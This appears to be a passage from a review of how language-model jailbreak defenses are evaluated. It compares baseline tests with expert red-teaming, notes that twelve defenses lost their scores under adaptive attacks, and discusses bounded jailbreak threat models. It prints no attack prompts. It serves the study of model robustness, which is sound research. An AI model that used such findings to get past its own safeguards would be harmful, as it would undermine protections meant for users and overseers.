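The experts raised Grok's figure from about 6% to 77% but left the order of the models the same. This supports the idea that a weak shared test can still show which model is weaker. However, both searches drew on the same pool of techniques, and neither used attacks that adapt to the model's answers. The two zeros are therefore much less informative than the high numbers. Timm and colleagues present the test as a minimum standard, meaning that a model that fails it is easy to misuse but one that passes is not necessarily secure. Croce and Hein had proposed AutoAttack in similar terms.

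The main difference is that good scores are less reliable for language-model defenses than for image classifiers. AutoAttack's scores for ordinary adversarially trained image classifiers have mostly held up, but none of the twelve language-model defenses came close to keeping its score. Nasr and colleagues write that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

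A narrower threat model might bring the two fields closer together. Rando and colleagues mention that a jailbreak could be limited to a fixed-length prefix or to small changes to a sentence, which would serve as the norm budget. They note that researchers have largely avoided such limits and prefer to study attackers who can write anything.
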